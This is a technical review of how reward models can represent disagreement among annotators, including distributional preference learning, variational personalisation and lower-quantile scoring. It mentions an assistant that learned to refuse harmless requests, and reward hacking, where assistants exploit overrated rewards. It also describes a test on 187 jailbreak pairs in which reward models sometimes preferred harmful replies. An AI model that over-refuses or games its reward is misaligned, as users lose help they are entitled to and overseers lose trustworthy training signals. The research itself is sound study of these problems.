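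The method can require many labels. Saravanan and colleagues sort questions by whether persistent disagreement and abstention exceed chosen cut-offs. To sort one question correctly with 95% probability, when both true values are at least 0.1 from the cut-offs, their guarantee requires about 15,300 repeated pairs of answers, 61,300 ordinary votes and 960 votes with the option to abstain. These numbers are very conservative, and in their simulations 512 ordinary votes and at most 64 of each extra kind were enough to sort questions reliably. However, the simulated data all followed the theory's assumptions.

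Even 64 repeats per pair is far too many for a dataset with thousands of pairs. A small calibration sample would be more realistic, and could show how much of the disagreement in a dataset is stable. This relies on the questionable assumption that a person's second answer is independent of the first, given their leaning. An annotator who chooses at random the first time and repeats that answer from memory will appear to have a firm opinion.

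Persistent disagreement also measures votes rather than utilities, so two firm camps score 1 whether they care a little or a great deal.

### Two different questions to one person

Shirali and colleagues need only two labels from the same person on different pairs. A developer can get these from an existing dataset if it records who made each label.

Their aim is to estimate how much the utility gap between two replies varies from person to person. Anonymous votes reveal only the average $\mathbb{E}[p]$, where $p$ is one person's chance of preferring the first reply. A population of indifferent people gives 50%, and so does one in which half have a gap of +1 and half have a gap of −1, although the variance is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. Shirali and colleagues prove that no M-estimator can consistently recover the variance from such data. (An M-estimator chooses its parameters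 by minimising a loss summed over examples. Maximum likelihood is one, so the result covers most practical methods, including DPL.)

With linked labels, a second model can learn the probability that one person makes a given choice on one pair and a given choice on another. The developer then feeds it the same pair twice. Call the result $J_1$, and call it $J_2$ when the second copy has its two replies in reverse order. Then

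$$J_1 = \mathbb{E}[p^2], \qquad J_2 = \mathbb{E}[p(1-p)], \qquad J_1 - (J_1 + J_2)^2 = \mathrm{Var}(p).$$

This quantity is a quarter of Saravanan and colleagues' persistent disagreement, and estimating it doesn't require asking anyone the same question twice. However, the model has to extrapolate to a situation that may never occur in its training data.

Dividing $\mathrm{Var}(p)$ by the squared slope of the logistic function at the average gap approximates the variance of utilities. For the population with gaps of +1 and −1, this gives 0.85, close to the true variance of 1. For gaps of +3 and −3, it gives 3.3, although the true variance is 9. The approximation understates strong disagreement because the logistic curve flattens at large gaps.

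Shirali and colleagues used the estimate to correct direct preference optimization, which trains an assistant on comparisons without a separate reward model. They tested the correction in a simulation with 40 possible prompts, 40 possible responses and three types of user. Uncorrected training favoured compromise responses, and the correction moved the assistant towards the responses with the highest average utility.

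A much richer dataset would hold a vote from every type of user on every pair. Then the unanimous votes carry the answer. If people choose by the BTL formula, the odds that everyone picks $a$ over everyone picking $b$ equal

$$\frac{P(\text{all pick } a)}{P(\text{all pick } b)} = \prod_{u} e^{\Delta_u} = e^{\sum_u \Delta_u},$$

where $\Delta_u$ is the utility gap for type $u$. Take three equally common types with gaps of 4, −1.5 and −1.5. Reply $a$ gets only 45% of individual votes, but when all three types agree, they agree on $a$ 2.7 times as often as on $b$, which correctly shows that its average utility is higher.

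However, they agree less than 5% of the time, so this method discards more than 95% of the data. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any training loss of this direct kind that finds the right assistant must discard the split votes. On HH-RLHF comparisons relabelled by three simulated types who preferred responses of different lengths, training only on unanimous votes raised a reward model's agreement with average utility from 89.6% to 93.9%.

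### How many repeats a ranking needs

Collecting a vote from every type requires knowing the types. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) worked out how many times each person must repeat a comparison to rank AI models by average utility when the types are unknown. They allowed every person to have different utilities for every task. The number of repeats needed grows in proportion to $\log(1/\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest difference in average utility between models, and no method can succeed with fewer.

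To see why the lower bound holds, suppose a person prefers $a$ with probability $p$. The chance of any particular sequence of $d$ answers is then a polynomial in $p$ of degree at most $d$. Even with unlimited people, the data therefore determine only the first $d$ moments of $p$, meaning the averages of $p, p^2, \dots, p^d$. The utility gap is proportional to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which isn't a polynomial, so two populations can share all $d$ moments and produce identical data while their average gaps have opposite signs. A polynomial can approximate the logarithm with an error that shrinks exponentially as $d$ grows, which is why a few more repeats help so much.

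The same idea gives a practical estimator. For $0<p<1$,

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{p^k - (1-p)^k}{k},$$

and $p^k$ is just the chance that $a$ wins $k$ comparisons in a row, so each term can come straight from the answers. With $d$ repeats one can estimate the first $d$ terms. For a true gap of 1, a single comparison gives 0.46 on average, three give 0.82 and five give 0.93.

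A more obvious approach does much worse. It estimates each person's gap by maximum likelihood, limits the estimate to the possible range, and averages over people. When the true gap is at the top of the range, the limit lowers overestimates but doesn't change underestimates, so the average is too low. Adding more people doesn't remove this bias, and the number of repeats has to grow like $1/\Delta^2$.

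Aiyer and Shao also propose a version that randomly chooses how many answers to use from each person and gives the later terms more weight to compensate. In simulations with $\Delta$ between 0.06 and 0.002, it used an average of 1 to 2.24 comparisons per person and task, although a few people had to answer many more times. Existing platforms would still have to change how they collect comparisons. A January 2024 dataset from LM Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, has 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three votes per user across all subjects.

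All of this assumes BTL choices with a known level of noise, and so infers how much people care from how inconsistent their choices are. But a person can be perfectly consistent about a trivial matter. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' original model, people make no errors once the hidden context is fixed (unless one counts the errors as part of that context), so repeating a comparison would reveal the direction of each preference but not its strength. The utility variance and the unanimous votes in Shirali and colleagues' methods depend on the same noise assumption. Anchor labels from people would avoid it, because annotators would judge the level of quality directly.

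### Choosing the best of three

Anonymous people who each answer once can also provide more information if they are shown three replies. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) assume that a reply has known features, such as length and formality, and that a person's utility is a weighted sum of them. The weights vary from person to person, and the goal is to recover their distribution.

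Pairs are not enough. If half the population has some set of weights and the other half has exactly the opposite, every pair splits 50–50, just as it would if nobody cared. Now offer a short, a medium and a long reply, with a single feature equal to −1, 0 and 1. If nobody cares about length, each reply gets a third of the choices. If half the people have a weight of 3 and half a weight of −3, the medium reply gets

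$$\frac{1}{e^{3} + 1 + e^{-3}} \approx 4.7\%$$

and the other two get about 48% each. A single three-way question thus separates two populations that no set of pairwise votes can.

Chidambaram and colleagues use a general result from econometrics that Fox and others proved in 2012. With three or more options, one choice from each of an unlimited number of people identifies the whole distribution of weights. This holds if the features vary enough around zero, if they are independent of who is answering, and if the distribution doesn't have extremely heavy tails. Annotators have to read one more reply. The first condition is harder to meet, because a reward model has to learn its features and nobody knows in advance which ones matter.

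In their experiment, three simulated personalities, two with exactly opposite tastes, chose among short personality descriptions such as "act wild and crazy". Each simulated person answered once. The researchers then used expectation-maximisation, alternating between estimating each person's type and training a separate assistant for each type. Three-way choices raised accuracy for the two opposed personalities from 51.5% to 58.4% and from 55.0% to 58.4%, but lowered it for the third from 65.1% to 63.4%. Assistants trained with the true types reached 71% to 77%. Identification with unlimited data therefore does not guarantee good estimates with a realistic amount.

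### Inferring the hidden variable

If each annotator provides several labels, a developer can try to infer the hidden context behind the spread as well as measure it. This can recover information that DPL discards about which users like which replies. Suppose each of two replies is excellent for half the users and useless for the rest. The same half may like both replies, or each half may like a different one. DPL would ideally learn the same two distributions in both cases, but in the second the developer could satisfy everyone by giving each user the right reply.

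Variational Preference Learning (VPL), which Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, learns such links. One network, the encoder, reads a few of a person's labelled comparisons and outputs a normal distribution over a vector $z$, which stands for that person's hidden context. A second network scores a reply given $z$. Training maximises

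$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid \text{labels})}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat u(a,z) - \hat u(b,z)\big)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid \text{labels})\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big),$$

where $a$ is the winner. The first term rewards correct predictions of the person's votes. The second penalises distributions that stray from a standard normal, so the encoder uses $z$ only when it helps. To serve a new user, the system asks for a handful of comparisons and infers $z$ from the answers. In simulated control tasks, choosing the most informative questions achieved the same performance with half as many.

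Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on text by simulating users who judged replies either by helpfulness or by honesty. They removed the pairs on which the users agreed, so a model without information about the user could hardly beat 50%. With GPT-2 as the language model, VPL predicted 74.8% of the users' choices, DPL 49.6% and BTL 49.8%. The result shows that a few labels can reveal a user's type, but it doesn't test whether DPL's spread identifies divisive replies.

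VPL doesn't recover how much people care, either. Comparisons don't determine the scale of each person's utilities, and Poddar and colleagues found that the learned scores had very different scales for different values of $z$. To correct this, they scored each reply by its average chance of beating other replies, given $z$. That is a Borda count for one person, so the student who needs the grant and the student it mildly annoys again count about equally.

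The encoder can also fail without any visible sign. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that VPL sometimes does not use $z$ at all. This can happen because the text of the replies already predicts many votes, and an encoder that outputs the same distribution for everyone incurs no penalty. With four simulated types and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, VPL had in effect become a single-score model, and its accuracy was 57.1%, against 57.4% for BTL and 57.7% for DPL.

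Kim and Kim's remedy uses an imaginary annotator who makes the opposite choice on every pair. If the encoder uses the labels, this annotator's average $z$ should be the mirror image of the real one's, and an added loss enforces this. Together with a more flexible distribution for $z$ and a change to how the scoring network uses $z$, this raised accuracy to 62.2%. The annotator types were again simulated, so these tests don't show how cleanly real annotators fall into groups.

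In a more realistic test, Chidambaram and colleagues used polling data from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan to simulate people who each answered 32 questions. Their grouping method, which had no country labels, raised accuracy for Britain, the smallest group, from 68.1% to 71.0%. Accuracy for the other three countries changed by between −1.7 and +1.3 percentage points.

Other methods look for viewpoints without knowing who cast which vote. In Pareto-optimal preference learning, the developer keeps a set of reward functions. A function can be in the set only if no other function agrees with all the same votes and at least one more. In the Pell Grant example, a function that ranks the grant reply high and one that ranks it low both qualify. The set preserves the minority's view, but it doesn't show how common that view is, and a single mistaken vote can produce a viewpoint that nobody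 holds.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, by Halpern and colleagues, proposes representing the missing proportions with a calibrated ensemble of reward functions. For every pair of replies, the share of functions that prefer one should match the share of annotators who do. Five functions, only one of which favours the grant reply, would reproduce the students' 80–20 vote. Three functions can also reproduce the majority cycle in which each reply beats the next with two-thirds of the vote, a cycle that neither form of DPL can represent.

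An ensemble can match the votes without representing viewpoints that annotators actually hold. Suppose annotators split evenly between $a$ and $b$ on one prompt and between $c$ and $d$ on another. An ensemble in which one function prefers $a$ and $c$ and the other prefers $b$ and $d$ is perfectly calibrated. So is one that pairs $a$ with $d$ and $b$ with $c$. A developer who had kept annotator identities could choose between the two ensembles by checking whether the people who picked $a$ also tended to pick $c$.

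## Ranking responses by the low end of the distribution

A developer who has only anonymous pairwise votes, with no anchor labels and no record of who voted, can still act on a wide distribution automatically. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed scoring each response by a lower quantile of its distribution instead of by its mean. They used the 1% quantile, the utility that a response falls below in only one hidden context out of a hundred. In the mean-and-variance model this is

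$$\mu + \Phi^{-1}(0.01)\,\sigma \approx \mu - 2.33\,\sigma,$$

so each extra unit of standard deviation costs a response as much as 2.33 units of mean.

Take two invented replies to a dangerous question, a full answer and a refusal:

| Reply | Mean | Standard deviation | 1% quantile |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full answer | 2 | 1.5 | −1.49 |
| Refusal | 1 | 0.5 | −0.16 |

The model predicts that the full answer will win 74% of votes, but the refusal has the higher 1% quantile. The ranking reverses when the multiple of $\sigma$ exceeds the gap in means divided by the gap in standard deviations. Here that ratio is 1, so any quantile below about 16% ranks the refusal first. The 2023 paper gives a real example, a question about which tools you need to cut down a stop sign. The single-score model scored the harmful reply higher. The mean-and-variance model also gave it the higher mean, but with so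 much more variance that its 1% quantile fell below that of the safe reply.

To find the 1% quantile in the categorical model, one adds up probabilities from the bottom of the grid until the total reaches 1%. Unlike a ranking by the mean, the resulting order stays the same however the grid values are spaced. But a ten-value grid gives only ten possible quantiles, so replies will often tie unless the developer interpolates. The 1% threshold is also so low that the entropy bonus alone can set the quantile, if it leaves slightly more than 1% of the probability on the lowest grid value.

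### The test on 187 pairs

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the rule on jailbreaks, prompts written to get a harmful response out of a chatbot. A harmful reply often rates well on helpfulness and badly on harmlessness. If DPL's spread reflects that conflict, penalising spread should favour the safe reply.

They started from an existing collection of ChatGPT and Claude replies to such prompts and kept the prompts to which one chatbot had replied safely and the other harmfully. This left 187 pairs. For each reward model they counted how often the harmful reply got the higher score. They also measured how often the model agreed with human labels on ordinary helpfulness comparisons. The combined training data were the HH-RLHF comparisons in which they had switched half the labels to the opposite objective. The sampling errors below are $\sqrt{p(1-p)/187}$, in percentage points:

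| Model and training labels | Ranked by | Harmful reply preferred | Sampling error | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Single-score, helpful only | Score | 52.4% | 3.7 | 72.6% |
| Single-score, harmless only | Score | 3.7% | 1.4 | 49.5% |
| Single-score, combined | Score | 25.1% | 3.2 | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, combined | Mean | 30.5% | 3.4 | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, combined | 1% quantile | 20.3% | 2.9 | 66.4% |
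| Categorical, combined | Mean | 32.1% | 3.4 | 66.2% |
| Categorical, combined | 1% quantile | 13.4% | 2.5 | 66.2% |

The categorical model gives the stronger result. When it ranked replies by their 1% quantile, it preferred the harmful one in 25 pairs, compared with 47 for the single-score model. That difference of 11.7 percentage points is about 2.9 standard errors, treating the two results as independent samples. The mean-and-variance model preferred the harmful reply in 38 pairs, and a difference of only nine from the single-score model could easily be chance. A paired comparison would probably be more precise, because every model judged the same pairs. However, these standard errors leave out variation between training runs.

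The improvement looks larger when the baseline is each DPL model's own ranking by the mean. Switching from the mean to the 1% quantile moved the mean-and-variance model from 57 pairs to 38. But its ranking by the mean was ten pairs worse than the single-score model's, so only nine of those 19 pairs are an improvement over the single-score model. The single-score model is the fairer baseline because a developer would otherwise have used it.

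Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that the rule doesn't hurt accuracy on harmless prompts, which slightly overstates their results. The mean-and-variance model's helpfulness accuracy fell by two points under the rule. The categorical model's accuracy didn't change, but it was already two points below the single-score model's.

The test measures how a reward model ranks two fixed replies and did not involve training a chatbot. Training would push a chatbot towards whatever replies score highest, which might include harmful ones to which the reward model mistakenly gives a narrow distribution. The safe and harmful replies in each pair also came from different chatbots, so differences in style could have affected the scores. The helpfulness measure does not show how often the rule would favour refusing a harmless request.

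The test does not explain why the rule ranks the harmful reply lower rather than the refusal. The two objectives also conflict over a refusal, which is harmless but unhelpful, and comparisons alone do not show which of two replies varies in utility. The fitted models must have tended to give the harmful replies wider distributions, since otherwise ranking by a low quantile would not have helped. A different dataset could produce the opposite pattern, and the rule would then favour the harmful replies.

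If the developer knows which objective each label reflects, a more direct solution is to train separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness and combine their scores. The 2023 paper recommends the quantile when nobody recorded the objective, for example because annotators interpreted the same instructions differently.

### Disagreement among people and doubt about the score

Most later work on penalising uncertain replies aims instead to prevent reward hacking, where an assistant learns to produce replies that the reward model overrates. The model is most likely to overrate replies where its training data are thin, so developers subtract a penalty for estimation uncertainty from its score. *RewardUQ* frames estimating this uncertainty as predicting upper and lower confidence bounds around the true reward.

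The penalty for estimation uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate, but the penalty for hidden context does not. Suppose people's utilities for a reply have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, and a developer can ask for those utilities directly. The lower 1% confidence bound on the mean is 0.53 with 100 ratings and 0.95 with 10,000. The 1% quantile of people's utilities is −3.65 however many ratings the developer collects. Subtracting for estimation uncertainty guards against a mistake about the average, and almost everyone who wants a good average would accept some version of it. Subtracting for hidden context lowers a reply's score because of the people it serves worst, even when the developer knows the average exactly, so the choice to do it is a judgement about whose interests should count for more.

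Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a penalty from the usual training objective, in which an assistant maximises its reward minus $\beta$ times its divergence from the starting model. They let the reward $r$ for a reply have a distribution $p$ and ask what single number should stand in for it. Their pessimistic answer imagines an adversary who may replace $p$ with a worse distribution $Q$ but pays for moving away from $p$:

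$$r_{\text{pess}} = \inf_Q \big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\} = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

Their optimistic answer treats $e^{r/\beta}$ as the probability that the reply is optimal (after shifting rewards so that the highest is 0) and averages that probability over $p$:

$$r_{\text{opt}} = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{r/\beta}\big].$$

When $p$ is normal, the pessimistic and optimistic values reduce to $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\beta)$ and $\mu + \sigma^2/(2\beta)$. With a mean and standard deviation of 1 and $\beta = 0.5$, the same reply is worth 0 or 2. The distribution gives no reason to choose one sign over the other. Hahami and colleagues choose the minus sign to prevent reward hacking, and they say the variance is useful for this only if it tracks epistemic uncertainty. Their argument therefore supports a penalty for disagreement within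 an ensemble of reward models, but not for DPL's spread, which would remain even with unlimited data.

The same formula can also be used to penalise replies that users disagree about. Dorka did this by training a chat model to maximise the average of $-e^{-\lambda r}$ over the distribution that a quantile reward model predicts. This average ranks replies in the same order as the pessimistic formula with $\lambda = 1/\beta$, because each quantity rises whenever the other does. Dorka's stated reason for penalising disagreement is that even occasional bad replies put people off. The resulting chat model produced fewer extremely negative replies than one trained on a single score. A developer who adopts the formula still has to decide which kind of variance to put into it.

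The experiments since 2023 mostly support the argument based on estimation uncertainty. When Fang and colleagues used their anchored model to pick the best of up to 64 replies, ranking by lower quantiles selected replies that the judge scored higher on average. The judge was again a single-score reward model, so there was no group of people whose preferences an average could hide. Most likely, the replies with a large predicted standard deviation tended to be those whose predicted mean was too high.

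Sun and colleagues did train an assistant. They subtracted $\lambda u$ from each reply's mean, where $u$ is the average overlap between its distribution and those of other replies. For two normal distributions with standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, let $v$ be the sum of the variances and $d$ the distance between the means. The overlap is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_1\sigma_2}{v}}\;e^{-d^2/(4v)}.$$

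They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on prompts from HH-RLHF, and GPT-4o-mini compared its replies with GPT-4o's. With the penalty, the model's win rate peaked at 54.7% after 960 training steps. With a standard reward model, it peaked at 49.1% after 640 steps and then declined. The best of three methods based on an ensemble of five reward models reached 50.3%. Each figure is the best point on a curve, so it slightly overstates the method's performance. A penalty size of $\lambda = 10$ worked best. With $\lambda = 0$, the results were close to those of the standard reward model, and with $\lambda = 50$, the model failed to learn a stable strategy.

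This is weak evidence for penalising spread, because overlap can fall as spread rises. If the other replies have a standard deviation of 1, a reply with the same mean and standard deviation overlaps with them completely, so $u$ is 1. If its standard deviation is 10 instead, $u$ falls to 0.44. At $\lambda = 10$, the penalty is therefore 4.4 units for the very divisive reply and 10 for the ordinary one. When Sun and colleagues subtracted a multiple of $\sigma$ directly, the assistant did worse than with the overlap penalty.

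The examples also show that training an assistant on a more cautious reward doesn't necessarily make it refuse more. The assistant trained on the standard reward model had started refusing harmless requests, apparently because the model scored refusals too highly. The assistant trained with the penalty answered these requests normally.

Some methods combine both kinds of uncertainty into one discount. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) gives less weight to rewards when either disagreement within an ensemble or variability among annotators is high. When Singha added 10 to 30% random noise to the annotations, the method kept safety violations near zero, while the baselines' violations rose almost in proportion to the noise. Discounting is the right response to random noise, which doesn't reflect anyone's interests, but the result doesn't show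 what happens when annotators vary because they need different things.

### The Pell Grant objection

Lower-quantile scoring does badly on the example that opens the 2023 paper. Suppose that mentioning the Pell Grant is worth 20 units to the 20% of students with low incomes and −1 unit to everyone else. The mention has an expected utility of 3.2 and a standard deviation of 8.4, so a normal distribution with those values has a 1% quantile of about −16, although no student loses more than 1 unit. Scoring by that quantile would rank a reply that mentions the grant well below one that doesn't, even though the minority needs the information and the reply that includes it has the higher average utility.

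Making the grant more valuable to the low-income students lowers its score. If the grant is worth $G$ to them, the mean is $0.2G - 0.8$, the standard deviation is $0.4(G+1)$, and the score, which is the normal 1% quantile, is about $-0.73G - 1.73$. Each extra unit of benefit raises the mean by 0.2 but lowers the score by about 0.73. A larger benefit lowers the score whenever the group that benefits makes up less than about 84% of the population.

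Part of the fault lies with the normal curve, which is symmetric and so treats a large gain for a few people as if it were also a large loss for a few. Compare the grant reply with an invented harmful reply that has the same mean and standard deviation:

| Reply | Worth to 80% | Worth to 20% | Mean | Standard deviation | Normal 1% quantile | True 1% quantile |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pell Grant | −1 | 20 | 3.2 | 8.4 | −16.3 | −1 |
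| Harmful | 7.4 | −13.6 | 3.2 | 8.4 | −16.3 | −13.6 |

A categorical model can distinguish the grant reply from the harmful one, which the normal formula can't do, if the data include comparisons with bad replies. Suppose everyone agrees that a third reply is worth −5. The grant reply beats it every time, while the harmful reply loses to it a fifth of the time. To fit those votes, a categorical model has to put some of the harmful reply's probability below −5 and keep the grant reply's probability above it. This may be one reason the categorical model did better on the 187 pairs, though the entropy bonus and the coarse grid make it hard to be sure.

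Hahami and colleagues point out the same weakness in their normal formula. When eight reward models in an ensemble rate a reply highly and two flag it, strong pessimism can push the score below the lowest of the ten individual scores. For the grant reply with $\beta = 10$, the normal formula gives −0.33 and the exact one gives 0.93. The normal formula ranks the grant reply below an alternative worth 0 to everyone whenever $\beta$ is below about 11, while the exact formula does so only when $\beta$ is below about 4.5. Hahami and colleagues suggest quantile-based measures as more robust for rewards with very heavy tails.

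A better-shaped distribution reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The true 1% quantile of the grant reply is −1, so the reply still ranks below an alternative worth 0. The same is true at every quantile up to the 80th percentile. A quantile also doesn't reflect how high the utilities above it are. A reply with utility 10 for 98% of people and −2 for the other 2% has a lower 1% quantile than a reply with utility −1.9 for everybody, and very few people would want an assistant that chose the second.

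Defenders of the rule can answer that some bad outcomes are severe enough to outweigh a better average. For example, a suggested drug dose might be worth 2 units to 95% of readers and −20 to the 5% who have kidney disease. Its mean is 0.9, which is higher than the mean of a reply that tells readers to ask a pharmacist and is worth 0.5 to all of them. Many developers would still prefer the second reply, and the rule would also rank it higher because its 1% quantile is 0.5, compared with −20 for the first.

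If a utility of −20 fully captured the harm, the average would already account for it. The case for ranking by the low end is stronger when the utilities come from comparisons, which don't record how much worse a reply is for someone. A developer who knows that the harm is grave can compensate by giving the low end extra weight. But comparisons understate the value of the grant in the same way, so the rule is justified only if the developer knows, from outside the data, that the serious stakes lie at the low end. That assumption is plausible for drug doses and dangerous instructions, but wrong for financial aid. A sensible compromise would be to use the low quantile only for prompts where a bad reply could do serious damage. For other prompts, a wide distribution could lead the assistant to ask a question, such as whether the student expects to need help with fees.

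### Assigning drivers to riders

Planners outside AI chat also use learned preference distributions to avoid bad outcomes. In *Contextual Preference Distribution Learning*, Hudson, Charlin and Frejinger (2026) simulated a ridesharing company whose drivers don't always take the recommended route. Each driver picks the route they like best, based on preferences the company can't see. The company observes the features of each road segment and how often drivers choose it, and a model uses this data to learn a distribution over how undesirable drivers find each segment.

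The company then samples many possible sets of driver preferences and assigns drivers to riders to minimise the conditional value at risk, which here means the average cost in the worst 5% of scenarios. Unlike a quantile, this measure reflects how bad the worst cases are. A reply that did enormous harm to one person in 200 could have an excellent 1% quantile, but the average of its worst 1% of outcomes would be poor.

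The case for caution is also simpler here than for a chatbot. Any rider might get a driver who takes an odd route, so every rider has some reason to want protection from the worst cases. With the admissions assistant, avoiding small losses for the majority always takes the benefit away from the same low-income students.

Hudson and colleagues measured what they call post-decision surprise, the squared difference between the cost the company expected from an assignment and its true expected cost. Their method reduced average surprise by a factor of 2.4 to 114 compared with a planner that knew drivers' true average preferences but ignored their spread. Compared with risk-averse planners that used other learning methods, the factor was 1.6 to 25. These figures all come from simulated data and measure how reliable the company's predictions were, not how quickly riders were picked up.

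The rival risk-averse planners were too cautious, so their drivers were seldom late but often early. In the simulation, road segments with high average costs also tended to have high variance. Hudson and colleagues suspect that the rival models learned the reverse, predicting that segments would have either a high cost or a high variance. Hudson and colleagues' model could make the same error but needed less data to correct it, and its results were close to those of a planner given the true distributions.
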